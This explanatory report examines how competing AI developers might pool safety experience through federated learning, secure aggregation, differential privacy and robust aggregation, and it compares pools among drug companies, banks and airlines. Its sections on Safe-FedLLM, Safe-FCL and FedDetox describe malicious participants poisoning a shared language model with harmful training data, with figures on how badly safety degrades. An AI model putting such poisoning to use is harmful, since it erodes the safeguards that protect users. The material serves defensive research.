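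In the experiments, ten simulated agents with different networks and learning rates learned to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and keep a pendulum upright. The table gives the average reward for all ten agents over the whole of training.

| Exchange of answers | Pole | Spacecraft | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 38 | 154 |
| Every 20 rounds | 287 | 61 | 266 |
| Every 5 rounds | 338 | 92 | 327 |

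On the pole task, agents that exchanged answers needed about 700 rounds to reach a reward of 300, while agents training alone needed 1,200 rounds. The weakest agents gained most, and a few did slightly worse when exchanges were rare. But every agent practiced in a copy of the same environment and could have learned the whole task alone. The tests therefore show that different kinds of systems can help each other learn faster, but they don't show that such systems can fill gaps in each other's coverage.

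The explanation for the faster learning also depends on agreement. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, the exchange reduces random variation in training only if the direction that raises a participant's own reward is close enough to the direction that brings it nearer the average. For a developer with unique experience of a hazard, the two directions may conflict in exactly the situation where its knowledge is most valuable.

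Language models produce free text rather than choosing from a few actions, so companies would have to simplify further by agreeing on response categories such as comply, refuse or ask. They would also have to put each hazard on the list before anyone could learn about it, and a company may not want to list an incident it has kept private.

### Passing on successes between unlike models

Unlike language models can also learn from one another's text. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained small models side by side on the same problems, while each kept its own parameters. In the usual form of this training, a model writes several answers to each problem, five in this case, and a program checks them. Training then favors answers that did better than the group's average:

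advantage of answer i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5) / 5

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of the five answers is correct, its advantage is 0.8 and each wrong answer's is −0.2. If all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that finds the right answer 5% of the time will get all five wrong 77% of the time, so it learns slowly on the problems where it most needs to improve.

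Liu and colleagues compared three ways for a model to use the experience of other models that may have solved the same problem. In the first, the models trained on each other's complete attempts, right or wrong. In the second, each model trained only on its own attempts, but these were judged using the other models' scores as well. In the third, a model received a correct answer from another model only after failing all five of its own attempts.

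Sharing verified successes worked best. In the main test, with two models on mathematics problems, training alone raised their accuracy by 16.9 and 21.5 points over the untrained versions, while training with shared successes raised it by 17.9 and 25.3 points. Sharing scores had a smaller effect because it can lower a failing model's marks but cannot supply a better answer.

Sharing complete attempts lowered the models' average accuracy. A model seldom produces another model's wording, so training on that wording can change the model too much and in the wrong direction. The researchers corrected for this by comparing how likely each model was to write a given answer. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers added up the log-probabilities within each word and spread the total evenly over the learner's tokens for that word. Without the correction, one model's final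 accuracy was 58% instead of 69%, and the other's fell from a peak of about 54% to 46%.

Timing may matter too, which is a concern for companies that want to exchange old logs. Liu and colleagues also trained the two models separately, collected their successes, and then trained each on the other's. The models' accuracy was 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than after training alone. But the later training also used a different method with a higher learning rate, and it covered problems that the learner could already solve.

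Llama and Ministral, a pair of models from different companies, benefited far more. On several sets of general-knowledge questions, they scored 10 to 30 points higher than when each trained alone. Part of this gain may have come from learning the answer format. The checker accepted only exact matches in a particular kind of box, so a successful answer from the other model also demonstrated the required layout. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

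Every model worked on every problem, so the experiments test differences in skill, not uneven coverage. To use the method, a company would have to show its rivals the situation as well as the successful response, which rules out most private user records. It would also need a reliable way to check success. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but people may disagree about the right reply to a suspicious request. The method is better suited to shared red-team tests with a clear outcome, such as whether an agent stayed within its permitted scope.

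### Joining separately trained modules

A mixture-of-experts model contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each piece of text. Its output for an input x is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

output(x) = g_1(x) · M_1(x) + g_2(x) · M_2(x) + …

Here M_i is expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it for input x. The weights change with the input, so this design brings back weighting by situation. Importance averaging weights each developer by how often it has visited a cell, whereas the router weights each expert by how well the input matches its training data.

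In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used this design to combine models without moving the data. They began with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each simulated data owner took a copy, added an expert and trained it on its own text, while the public part stayed fixed. Each owner also supplied a list of numbers describing its kind of text, and the router compares each input with these lists. The owners never exchanged updates during training, and anyone can later remove an expert without retraining the rest.

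In one test, a single owner had the mathematics data and another had the code. The scores compare what happened to their knowledge.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| The owner's own model | 50.4 | 22.4 | 42.5 (mathematics), 27.5 (code) |
| Plain average of all models | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
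| One model trained on all the data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

This is the clearest example with language models of how averaging can lose one participant's knowledge. The mathematics owner raised its score by 42 points. The plain average kept only 9 of those points, while FlexOlmo kept all 42. FlexOlmo also kept about three quarters of the code owner's gain and of the overall gain from training on all the data. The model trained on all the data used about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. With equal computation and half the data, its average score was 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo's.

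The experts must be trained to work with the same public model. When Shi and colleagues left out that part of the training, the average score fell to 38.8, no better than plain averaging. An aggregator therefore could not expect modules that companies had built independently to work together.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to later stages of training and included a safety expert that learned to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The original model scored 51.3 on safety. A combined model with experts for mathematics, code and tool use scored 74.9, and adding the safety expert raised this to 94.0, almost as high as the 94.6 that the safety expert scored before the merger. Scores for mathematics, code and tool use hardly changed.

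In the same study, plain averaging failed when the separate models had first gone through long training on specialized text. Their average scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the original model, and 9.1 on safety. Without that training, the average scored 36.9 overall and 78.5 on safety. A common starting point is therefore not enough if the models then become too different.

The combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, a larger drop than when the researchers retrained one model on everything. The router also needed training examples from every domain. A 5% sample of the data from one training stage was enough, but rival companies would still have to hand over some records. Shi and colleagues avoided this by training the router on public text that resembled each owner's data, and in one version they skipped that training altogether.

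Both studies used base models of 7 billion parameters, and one team trained all the parts. Large developers are unlikely to rebuild their flagship products around a common public model. They could more plausibly use one to review requests or monitor agents, where a smaller model might be good enough.

Overlap between modules could be harder to handle than size. The experts in these tests covered clearly different subjects, such as mathematics and tool use. Several companies' safety modules would overlap heavily and might respond differently to similar requests. In FlexOlmo, each expert learns when to take over from the public model, but training never compares two owners' experts directly. The router could therefore send an unusual request to the module from the company with the most similar-looking records instead of the one from the company that had encountered the hazard.

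## What contributors reveal, and whether their contributions can be trusted

A pool can combine its members' contributions without seeing any of them separately. This protects a developer least when it is the only one to have met a hazard, because no other member's data can hide its own. Its contribution may also be rejected, since rules that guard against false contributions discard whatever most members do not report. The developer may also prefer not to report the hazard, because pooling helps its rivals with that hazard but doesn't help the developer itself.

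### What visit counts show

Importance averaging requires companies to send visit counts, which doubles the communication, as Woo and colleagues note. In a safety pool, these counts also show the aggregator what has gone wrong at each company. A count of 50 for "agent finds a stranger's password and uses it" means that the company's agents did this 50 times since the last exchange.

Leaving out the counts would not hide much. In Q-learning an entry changes only when the developer visits that cell, so the aggregator could compare the table it sent with the one it got back and see where the developer had new experience. Federated learning on phone keyboards has the same problem. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) that the server doesn't need to look at any one person's update, because it only uses sums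 of many people's updates.

### Adding up masked numbers

Secure aggregation lets the aggregator learn the sum of members' contributions without seeing any individual contribution. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which every pair of members agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the aggregator adds everything up. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so a masked contribution could stand for any value.

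Here three developers add up their counts for one cell, with numbers that wrap around at 1,000:

| Developer | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +417, +268 | 688 |
| B | 0 | −417, +905 | 488 |
| C | 12 | −268, −905 | 839 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 2,015, which wraps to 15 |

If C's message never arrived, its masks would stay in the other two numbers and spoil the total. Each member therefore splits the key to its masks into encrypted pieces beforehand and gives them to the others, who can rebuild the key if enough of them cooperate. But if the message was only late, rebuilding the key would remove its protection. So each member adds a second mask of its own, and the others never release the pieces for both the key and the second mask.

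The same method works for weighted averages. Importance averaging sets the common value of a cell to

(w_1 · Q_1 + … + w_K · Q_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Each developer k calculates w_k, the term (1 − η)^(−N_k) from the earlier weighting formula, and multiplies it by its estimate, Q_k. It then masks w_k · Q_k and w_k and sends both. The aggregator learns the total of each and divides the total of w_k · Q_k by the total of w_k, without seeing any company's count or table.

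### When only one developer has something to hide

Totals conceal their parts only if several of those parts are unknown. Suppose a cell has a common value of 4.0, and only one of four developers visits it, 50 times, ending with an estimate of 6.0. With a learning rate of 0.05, that developer's weight w is about 13. The other three developers each have a w of 1 and still report 4.0. The two totals are 13 × 6.0 + 3 × 4.0 = 90 and 13 + 3 = 16, so the new common value is about 5.6.

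An aggregator that suspects there was only one visitor can recover that developer's visit count and estimate from the totals. Subtracting the three idle developers' contributions leaves a w of 13, which means 50 visits, and an estimate of (90 − 12)/13 = 6.0. Only the company's name stays hidden. With two visitors, the totals would mix their counts and estimates.

In a small pool, the contributor's name may not stay hidden either. Members that did not visit the cell can rule themselves out, and if they compare notes, they can identify the one that did. With the settings Bonawitz and colleagues suggest, the guarantee for a pool of six covers an aggregator that colludes with one member. They also note that when every contribution but one is zero, the task amounts to sending an anonymous message. That could help a company warn its rivals without admitting to an incident, though with six possible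 senders, the details of the incident might identify the company.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any single record. The publisher adds random noise, and the guarantee compares two collections of records that differ in one record. For any set of possible results,

P(result from one collection) ≤ e^α · P(result from the other)

where a smaller α means more privacy. One record changes a count by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/α is enough. Laplace noise is usually small, and the chance that it exceeds x in either direction is e^(−x/scale). With a scale of 2, α is 0.5, and the noise stays within 6 of zero 95% of the time.

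| True count | Where 95% of published counts fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 to 6 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 |
| 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 |

The noise changes the common hazard's count by at most 0.2%, but it makes the rare hazard's count hard to tell from zero. A developer with three incidents publishes a negative number about 11% of the time, and one with no incidents publishes 3 or more equally often. The noise also distorts importance averaging. With a learning rate of 0.05, three visits should give a developer a w of 1.17, against 1 for a developer with none. With noise, w usually falls between 0.86 and 1.59 for the developer with three visits and between 0.74 and 1.36 for the one with none, so the developer without experience often gets more weight.

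Noise on this scale also fails to hide how many incidents a company has had, which is what the company most wants to hide. It protects one record, such as a single user's conversation. For a company with 50 incidents, the guarantee allows a published result to be up to e^25, or about 70 billion, times as likely as it would be with no incidents, which is no protection. Hiding all 50 would take a noise scale of 100, and the pool's members could not learn from the incidents with that much noise.

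Secure aggregation reduces how much precision the noise removes, because the pool can add noise once to the total instead of each member adding its own. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that this makes an average over groups of 1,024 users 32 times as precise. The gain is the square root of the group's size, so six companies would get only about 2.4 times the precision.

Privacy protection also makes contributions harder to check, because the aggregator never sees the individual values. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest participant could, for example, double its real values without anyone noticing. Cryptographic proofs that each value lies in a permitted range would have required more resources than the whole protocol. The paper also mentions Prio, a system that can check contributions by dividing the work among several servers that do not collude. A few companies could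 probably afford such servers, but a range check would still miss false values within the permitted range.

### Robust rules and rare knowledge

A contribution may be wrong because of a software fault, poor labeling or a deliberate lie. Importance averaging is especially vulnerable to lies because it relies on each developer to report its own experience. In the pool of four, a developer that falsely claimed 100 visits to a cell nobody else had visited would get 98% of the weight.

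Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of any one member. The simplest is the median, or middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbors. These rules work well if honest members send similar updates, but honest updates can differ when only one developer knows of a hazard. Suppose four developers rate the danger of a response from 0 to 1 and send 0, 0, 0 and 1. The plain average is 0.25, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so they discard the warning from the only developer that has seen the danger.

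The loss occurs even when everybody is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from the data of 20 honest participants. Some digits were much rarer than others. The table shows accuracy when all participants had similar data and when their data differed:

| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
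|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When contributors' data differed, models trained with the median or Krum had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. A safety pool that used these methods could do well on common misuse but learn nothing about rare hazards, and its overall accuracy would barely show the gap.

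Centered clipping lost nothing because it shortens unusual contributions instead of discarding them. Suppose the common value starts at 0, the three inexperienced developers repeat whatever the current value is, and the fourth keeps reporting 1. If each report is clipped to within 0.2 of the current value, the common value rises by 0.2/4 = 0.05 per round and reaches 0.8 after 16 rounds. A false report would move the common value just as fast, but the pool would have time to investigate it.

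### Why no rule can settle the matter

A better rule cannot fully solve this problem. An unusual update may be an attack, or it may come from a member with valuable specialized data, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot distinguish the two. In the example with reports of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the honest average is 0.25 if the fourth developer is honest and 0 if it is lying. The aggregator receives the same four numbers either way, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of these cases.

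Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. For any method, there are cases in which the error is at least of the order of

b · ζ²

where b is the share of dishonest members and ζ² measures how much the honest members' preferred changes to the model differ. More data or longer training does not reduce this error. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a later bound in a similar way, from two problems with different solutions that a robust rule cannot tell apart. Adding privacy does not remove the difficulty. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still has to assume a limit on how much honest members differ, because robustness is impossible without one.

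According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), a pool can also withstand dishonest members only if their share is at most 1/(B² + 2), where B measures how much the honest members' preferred changes differ relative to the average change. If all honest members want the same change, B is 0 and the limit is one half. In a pool of six with five honest members, if only one of the five has met a certain hazard, the other four see no reason to change the model. B² is then 4 and the limit is one sixth, which a single dishonest member already reaches.

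Karimireddy and colleagues offer two partial remedies. In one, called bucketing, the aggregator puts contributions into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Using groups of two raised the median's accuracy on the uneven digits from 80.4% to 95.6%. But if one member in a pool of six reports 1 and the rest report 0, the three group averages are 0, 0 and 0.5, and their median is still 0. Bucketing seems more useful when several members share an unusual experience.

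The other remedy is a model large enough to fit everyone's data. Honest members then increasingly agree about what still needs to change as training goes on, so dishonest updates stand out. The proof requires B² to be below 1/(60 · c · b), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With one dishonest member in six (b = 1/6) and c = 1, B² would have to be below 0.1, but it is 4 in the example. Large models may do better than this in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

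### Small pools of hospitals

Most tests of robust aggregation rules use dozens of participants. Hospitals are a closer match to AI companies, because usually only a few hospitals train a model together. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared eight aggregation rules on medical data from four hospitals, six regions and six skin-image centers, in 54,214 training runs.

Several robust rules do not work in groups this small. To withstand one bad member, Krum needs at least five members, and a stricter variant called Bulyan needs seven. With four members, the trimmed mean is the same as the median. If two of the four are bad, none of the robust rules is valid.

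Weighting members by their amount of data can also let one member determine the result. One skin-image center held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was that center's contribution. Importance weights would have the same effect in a safety pool. A developer with 13/16 of the weight in a cell would determine the weighted median there, which preserves its rare knowledge but leaves the pool unprotected if that developer is wrong.

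Malkani also separated the harm done by a bad member from the loss of its honest data by pairing each attack with a run in which the hospital was absent. When the largest skin-image center turned hostile, the loss of its data lowered the performance of the unweighted robust rules by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself lowered it by another 2.3 to 3.8. For rules whose protection depended on data weights, the attack lowered performance by 16.1 to 25.1 points. Excluding a suspect member can therefore reduce performance substantially if it has data that nobody else has.

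Even without an attack, the median and similar rules gave the least influence to the hospital with the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the patients. In the other two collections, larger institutions tended to lose influence. A big AI company with unusual experience could therefore lose influence under these rules despite its size.

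### Defenses for language models

Tests with language models suggest that it helps to examine what an update does instead of how unusual it is. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten participants that together trained a small add-on to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Honest participants trained on ordinary conversations and malicious ones on harmful examples. Each participant had 500 samples, and three took part in each of the 100 rounds.

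Tao and colleagues' defense uses a simple classifier that estimates how likely an update is to be malicious. They trained it beforehand on labeled examples of malicious and benign updates. During federated training, the aggregator gives suspicious participants less weight and skips a round if nearly all participants in it look suspicious.

Updates from honest participants change as the shared model changes, which makes the classifier less reliable. In the most successful version, each participant therefore also trains a separate "shadow" add-on used only for checking. The classifier examines this add-on after every local step, and the participant's weight is proportional to the seventh power of the share of steps that pass. The weight falls by about half if 10% of the steps look malicious, and by 92% if 30% do.

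The table shows how often the trained model responded safely to harmful requests, according to two automatic judges. The first looks for fixed patterns in the text, and the second is a language model.

| Training | Pattern judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious participants, plain averaging | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Three of ten malicious, plain averaging | 51.7% | 14.8% |
| Same, trimmed mean | 51.5% | 11.4% |
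| Same, variant of Krum | 60.2% | 20.6% |
| Same, Safe-FedLLM with shadow add-on | 91.9% | 77.1% |

Safe-FedLLM thus removed essentially all of the damage in this setting. With a different set of ordinary conversations, it scored 79.4% on the pattern judge, compared with 84.8% without malicious participants. Training took about 3% longer, and the shadow add-on doubled memory use.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older rules, which rely on an honest majority. When three participants are drawn at random from ten, at least two are malicious in about 18% of rounds. Six companies that all took part in every round would not have this problem. But random draws probably explain only part of the large gap between 60% and 92%.

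Rival developers would find the classifier harder to use because it needs labeled examples of malicious updates, the same random starting point for every participant, and retraining for each base model. The honest participants in the tests had no safety experience to contribute, so Tao and colleagues did not test whether the classifier would accept updates from a company that trains on records of attacks to learn to resist them. Those updates might look quite different from updates produced by training on ordinary conversations.

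New hazards also cause problems. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, introduced four types of risk to a similar pool one after another. The shadow version of Safe-FedLLM averaged 53.4% on the pattern judge after the first type, 80.5% after the third and 92.1% after the fourth. Ma and colleagues updated the classifier for each new type while limiting changes that would make it forget the old ones, and their version averaged 90.4%, 85.5% and 92.5% at the same points. Their classifier still needs examples of malicious updates for each new type, so somebody has to recognize the risk first. They did not test it against attackers that coordinate or adapt to the defense.

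Bad contributions can also come from honest members whose logs contain harmful exchanges. *FedDetox*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), screens these logs before training. Each participant runs a 25-million-parameter classifier trained to imitate a much larger safety model. When the classifier flags a request as unsafe, the participant adds a refusal and trains its model to prefer it to the harmful answer in the log.

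Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten participants, a model of 1.5 billion parameters and data in which 40% of the requests were harmful. The original model complied with 10.8% of harmful test requests. This rose to 30.8% after training on the unfiltered data, but only to 14.0% with FedDetox. Discarding the flagged records instead of rewriting them gave 25.6%, so about two thirds of FedDetox's improvement came from the rewriting. A safety pool should therefore keep its records of failures and add the right response to each. However, FedDetox only partly restored the score for truthful answers, which was 45.8% with clean data, 33.9% with unfiltered data and 38.9% with FedDetox.

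FedDetox works alongside secure aggregation because each company filters its own data, but it depends on each company filtering honestly. Safe-FedLLM can catch a dishonest member, but only if the aggregator sees each member's updates. To have both privacy and outside checks, a pool would need an aggregator that all its members trust, or cryptographic methods that can run the checks on hidden data.

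### When a rival gains from lying

Companies may send bad contributions without malice, simply because they gain from their competitors' mistakes. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) models participants that want an accurate result for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. It finds that these participants have reason to distort what they send so strongly that nobody learns from the pooled contributions.

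A company can lie without making its own result less accurate. In a small example, four companies estimate how many attacks in a thousand get past a common safeguard. Their honest estimates are 8, 10, 10 and 12, which average 10. If one of the companies with an estimate of 10 reports 50 instead, the average becomes 20. That company knows it added 40, so it can subtract a quarter of this from the published average and recover the honest average of 10, while its rivals are left with 20.

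Payments can remove the temptation to lie. Dorner and colleagues proposed charging participants more the further their reports are from the others'. If the charge is proportional to the squared distance from the other three companies' average, the honest report of 10 in the example costs nothing and the false report of 50 costs 40² = 1,600 units. The false report raises each rival's squared error by only 10² = 100, so even a low price per unit makes lying unprofitable. A pool that cannot exchange money could instead send less accurate results to members whose reports are far from the rest.

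But such a charge is highest for a developer with unique coverage. When the honest reports are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the fourth developer's report differs from the average of the others by 1, while each other developer's report differs by 1/3. Because the charge depends on the square of this difference, the fourth developer pays nine times as much as any other member for telling the truth. If it reported 0, nobody would pay anything. Like the median, this rule treats disagreement as evidence of error. A safety pool could limit the charge to cells where several members have experience.

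Unique reports need a different check, such as reproducing the hazard in a sandbox. If a company correctly reports that a safeguard fails half the time, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 independent trials is about one in a million. The other members should run these trials on the reporting company's model where they can, because the safeguard may work on their own models. If a hazard depends on circumstances that a sandbox cannot recreate, the pool would have to rely on an auditor who can inspect the original records.

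### Paying the developer that knows most

A company can also choose not to share its data. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) studies this choice with a standard economic model of a market. In the model, sharing becomes more attractive when the companies' products are less alike and when the learning task is harder. AI developers' chatbots and coding agents are close substitutes, which discourages sharing, but rare hazards are hard to learn about alone, which encourages it.

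A developer that alone has records of a rare hazard has the weakest reason to share them, because pooling does not speed up its own learning about that hazard, as the four-developer example showed. Suppose its records would save each of three rivals losses worth 10, for a total of 30, and that stronger competition from those rivals would lose it an amount equal to a fifth of their gains. Sharing would then leave it 6 worse off, with no benefit on that hazard. It might still join for help with common problems, but it would do better to share only its records of those.

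A payment of just over 2 from each rival would be enough to change this, and each rival would still gain almost 8. But they would struggle to agree on a price, because the rivals cannot judge what the knowledge is worth until they have seen it, and afterwards they no longer need to pay. The pool could avoid this by setting a fixed reward in advance for every new hazard that other members reproduce. It would have to limit the reward so that companies do not gain by causing incidents. Payments among competitors may also raise antitrust questions.

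The federation could also reward members by how much worse the common model becomes without their contributions. Malkani's runs with one hospital absent measure this. In the heart-disease data, the unweighted robust rules did 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points worse without the largest hospital's records. For a rare hazard, though, the method works only if the test includes that hazard. If the other members write the test, they will leave out what they have never seen, and the most valuable contribution may appear worthless. The company that reports the hazard would have to supply test cases along with its training data.

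A company may also lose less by sharing safety knowledge than by sharing other kinds, because a serious accident at one AI company could lead customers or governments to distrust all of them. In the example, sharing might prevent three accidents at rivals, each of which would have lost the sole holder 3. The holder would then save 9 and lose 6, so it would gain from sharing even without payment. This reasoning is strongest for disasters that would damage the whole industry, and much weaker for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, which may benefit the developer's rivals.

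## How rival drug companies, banks and airlines have pooled data

Rivals in other industries have pooled sensitive data, sometimes with clear gains. Ten drug companies slightly improved their models through federated learning, and five used it to build a protein model that beat the public models they compared it with. Thirteen banks have tested federated learning on artificial payment data. US airlines instead give their safety records to a trusted third party, which analyzes them centrally. Members of each pool have more in common than AI developers do, because they work with the same chemistry, payment system or aircraft types.

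| Project | What stayed with each member | What left it | Who combined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY (ten drug companies) | Molecules and test results | Changes to a common model | The project's own platform |
| AISB (five drug companies) | Protein structures | Changes to a common model | Apheris, a Berlin software company |
| Swift trial (13 banks) | Artificial payment records | Changes to a common model | Swift and its technology partners |
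| ASIAS (46 airlines) | None of the shared records | Flight data and incident reports | MITRE, a nonprofit research organization |

### Ten drug companies and a small gain

Drug companies test molecules in the laboratory and train models on the results to predict how other molecules will behave. They guard these results closely, but from 2019 to 2022 ten competitors, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained such models together in a European project called MELLODDY (网易, *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料*, 2026). Their combined data contained more than 2.6 billion measurements from over 40,000 laboratory tests on over 21 million molecules (Heyndrickx et al., *MELLODDY*, 2022).

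The companies had run different tests, so they used multi-task learning, in which one network predicts the results of many tests. All the tests share the network's early layers, which learn to describe molecules, and each test has its own output, so one company can help another without having run the same test. After each training step, the platform combined the companies' proposed changes under cryptographic protection, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023). Combining changes this often makes the choice of weights matter less, as in the simulation by Woo and colleagues.

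*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the project could not compare every molecule with every other, because even the fact that two companies have similar molecules is commercially sensitive. As a result, nobody could find out exactly how far the companies' collections overlapped. AI developers would have the same difficulty working out their joint coverage.

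All ten companies gained overall, though some may have improved only their classification models, which sort molecules into categories, or only their regression models, which predict a quantity. A company that gained overall could still have done worse on individual tests. A review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports that classification models gained 4% of the distance to a perfect score and regression models 2%. The companies' own classification models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, and their regression models between 0.3 and 0.4, so a classification score of 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71 and a regression score of 0.35 to about 0.36.

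Pooling did more to widen the range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions. The researchers measured this by conformal efficiency, which is roughly the share of molecules for which a model gives a single answer at a chosen level of confidence. The median gain among the companies was 12%. One would expect this benefit from pooling, since a molecule unfamiliar to one company may resemble some that another has tested.

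The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A likely reason is that every drug company has to run these tests, whereas tests against a particular disease target may matter to only one or two. If so, pooling helped most where the companies' problems were most alike. Heyndrickx and colleagues also found that more data kept improving the models, but by less and less. Cheap, rough measurements from automated screening helped too.

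### Five drug companies and a protein model

A later project reported much larger gains. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a model that predicts how the two fit together can save laboratory work. Public data for training such models are scarce. Only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 protein structures in the main public archive contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda privately held 20,167 more. With Apheris coordinating, they used these to train OpenFold3, a model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University.

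Training ran for almost a month. In each round, each company trained its copy on 16 processors for ten steps, sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, and waited for the others. Apheris made companies wait so that those with faster computers would not have more influence on the model, but this meant that every round took as long as the slowest company needed. In an example from Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, a company that takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round delays everyone by 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

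The companies tested the model on 1,056 structures they had kept out of training. The table shows how often each model described the contact surface accurately and how often it placed the drug molecule within 0.2 nanometers of its true position. The figures come from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, except those for Boltz-2, which 网易 reported.

| Model | Accurate contact surface | Molecule in the right place |
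|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model in the comparison | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Much of this improvement clearly came from the private data, because OpenFold3 did markedly worse than the federated model when the researchers trained it on the latest public structures alone. The federated model also got better at predicting how proteins attach to one another, a task it was not trained for. It got 62.6% of 443 such cases right, against about 40% for public models. A Q-table could not produce a side benefit like this because its entries are separate.

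It is less clear how much each company gained from its rivals' data. The federated model beat every model trained on a single company's data, but the test structures came from all five companies, and each had picked projects that the others were unlikely to have in their training data. If the single-company models were scored on this same test, most of its structures would have been unlike those they were trained on. The federated model may therefore have been the best across all five companies' projects without being much better than a company's own model on that company's projects.

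This also makes the contrast with MELLODDY look larger than it is. The protein project closed about a quarter of the distance between OpenFold3's original scores and 100%, while MELLODDY closed 4% at most. But MELLODDY started from each company's own model, already trained on that company's private data, while the protein project started from a public model. 网易 credits the larger gain to a better base model, more mature engineering and better federated algorithms. These may well have helped, but we can't tell by how much from the two figures. The protein model's makers have not yet tested it on public benchmarks or against the newest systems.

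The project also did not test what happens when only one company has some rare kind of knowledge. Each company contributed several thousand structures, so no contribution was much larger than the rest. In preparatory tests, Apheris compared plain averaging with DiLoCo, a method that needs fewer exchanges, but divided the data evenly among the simulated participants.

The companies seem satisfied. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, AISB Bind, which will predict how strongly molecules attach to proteins. Their decision to continue is useful evidence because the published results come mainly from Apheris, which supplies the technology. The contracts also give companies a reason to take part, since only those that join a project receive its model, which they own together.

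### Thirteen banks and artificial fraud

Fraud detection is closer to AI safety in that banks face opponents who change their methods. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning with 13 international banks. The plan was to use a central server and secure aggregation, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*.

The trials used ten million transactions, all artificial. Swift (2025) reported that the common model was twice as effective at detecting fraud as a model trained on one institution's data. That could mean catching 20% of frauds instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%. A model that catches twice as many frauds may also block more honest payments. The result also depends on how the designers spread the frauds among the banks. If they gave each bank only a few of the patterns, a model that learned from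 all 13 was bound to do much better. The comparison with a single institution's model also doesn't show which banks gained most.

The doubling applied to known types of fraud, so the trial provides little evidence about methods that no bank has seen. Fintech News Singapore reported that Swift planned to recruit more banks and then repeat the trial with real transactions. Until it does, the trial is better evidence that 13 banks can run a shared system than that the system would catch more criminals.

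In a separate trial, banks used privacy technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time, without a shared model. This may suit urgent cases better, because a bank that wants to stop a payment needs information about that account immediately and can't wait for a model to improve in the next round of training.

### Airlines and a trusted third party

US airlines have pooled safety data for much longer, and without federated learning. The industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) in October 2007. Four airlines agreed to share data at the start. The number later grew to 46, which account for over 99% of US airline operations, according to MITRE, which handles the data.

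The airlines contribute measurements recorded on routine flights and reports that employees file voluntarily. MITRE's analysts combine these with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures to work out what causes a problem. Participants receive the findings and can compare their own operations with the rest of the industry, but they do not train a common model.

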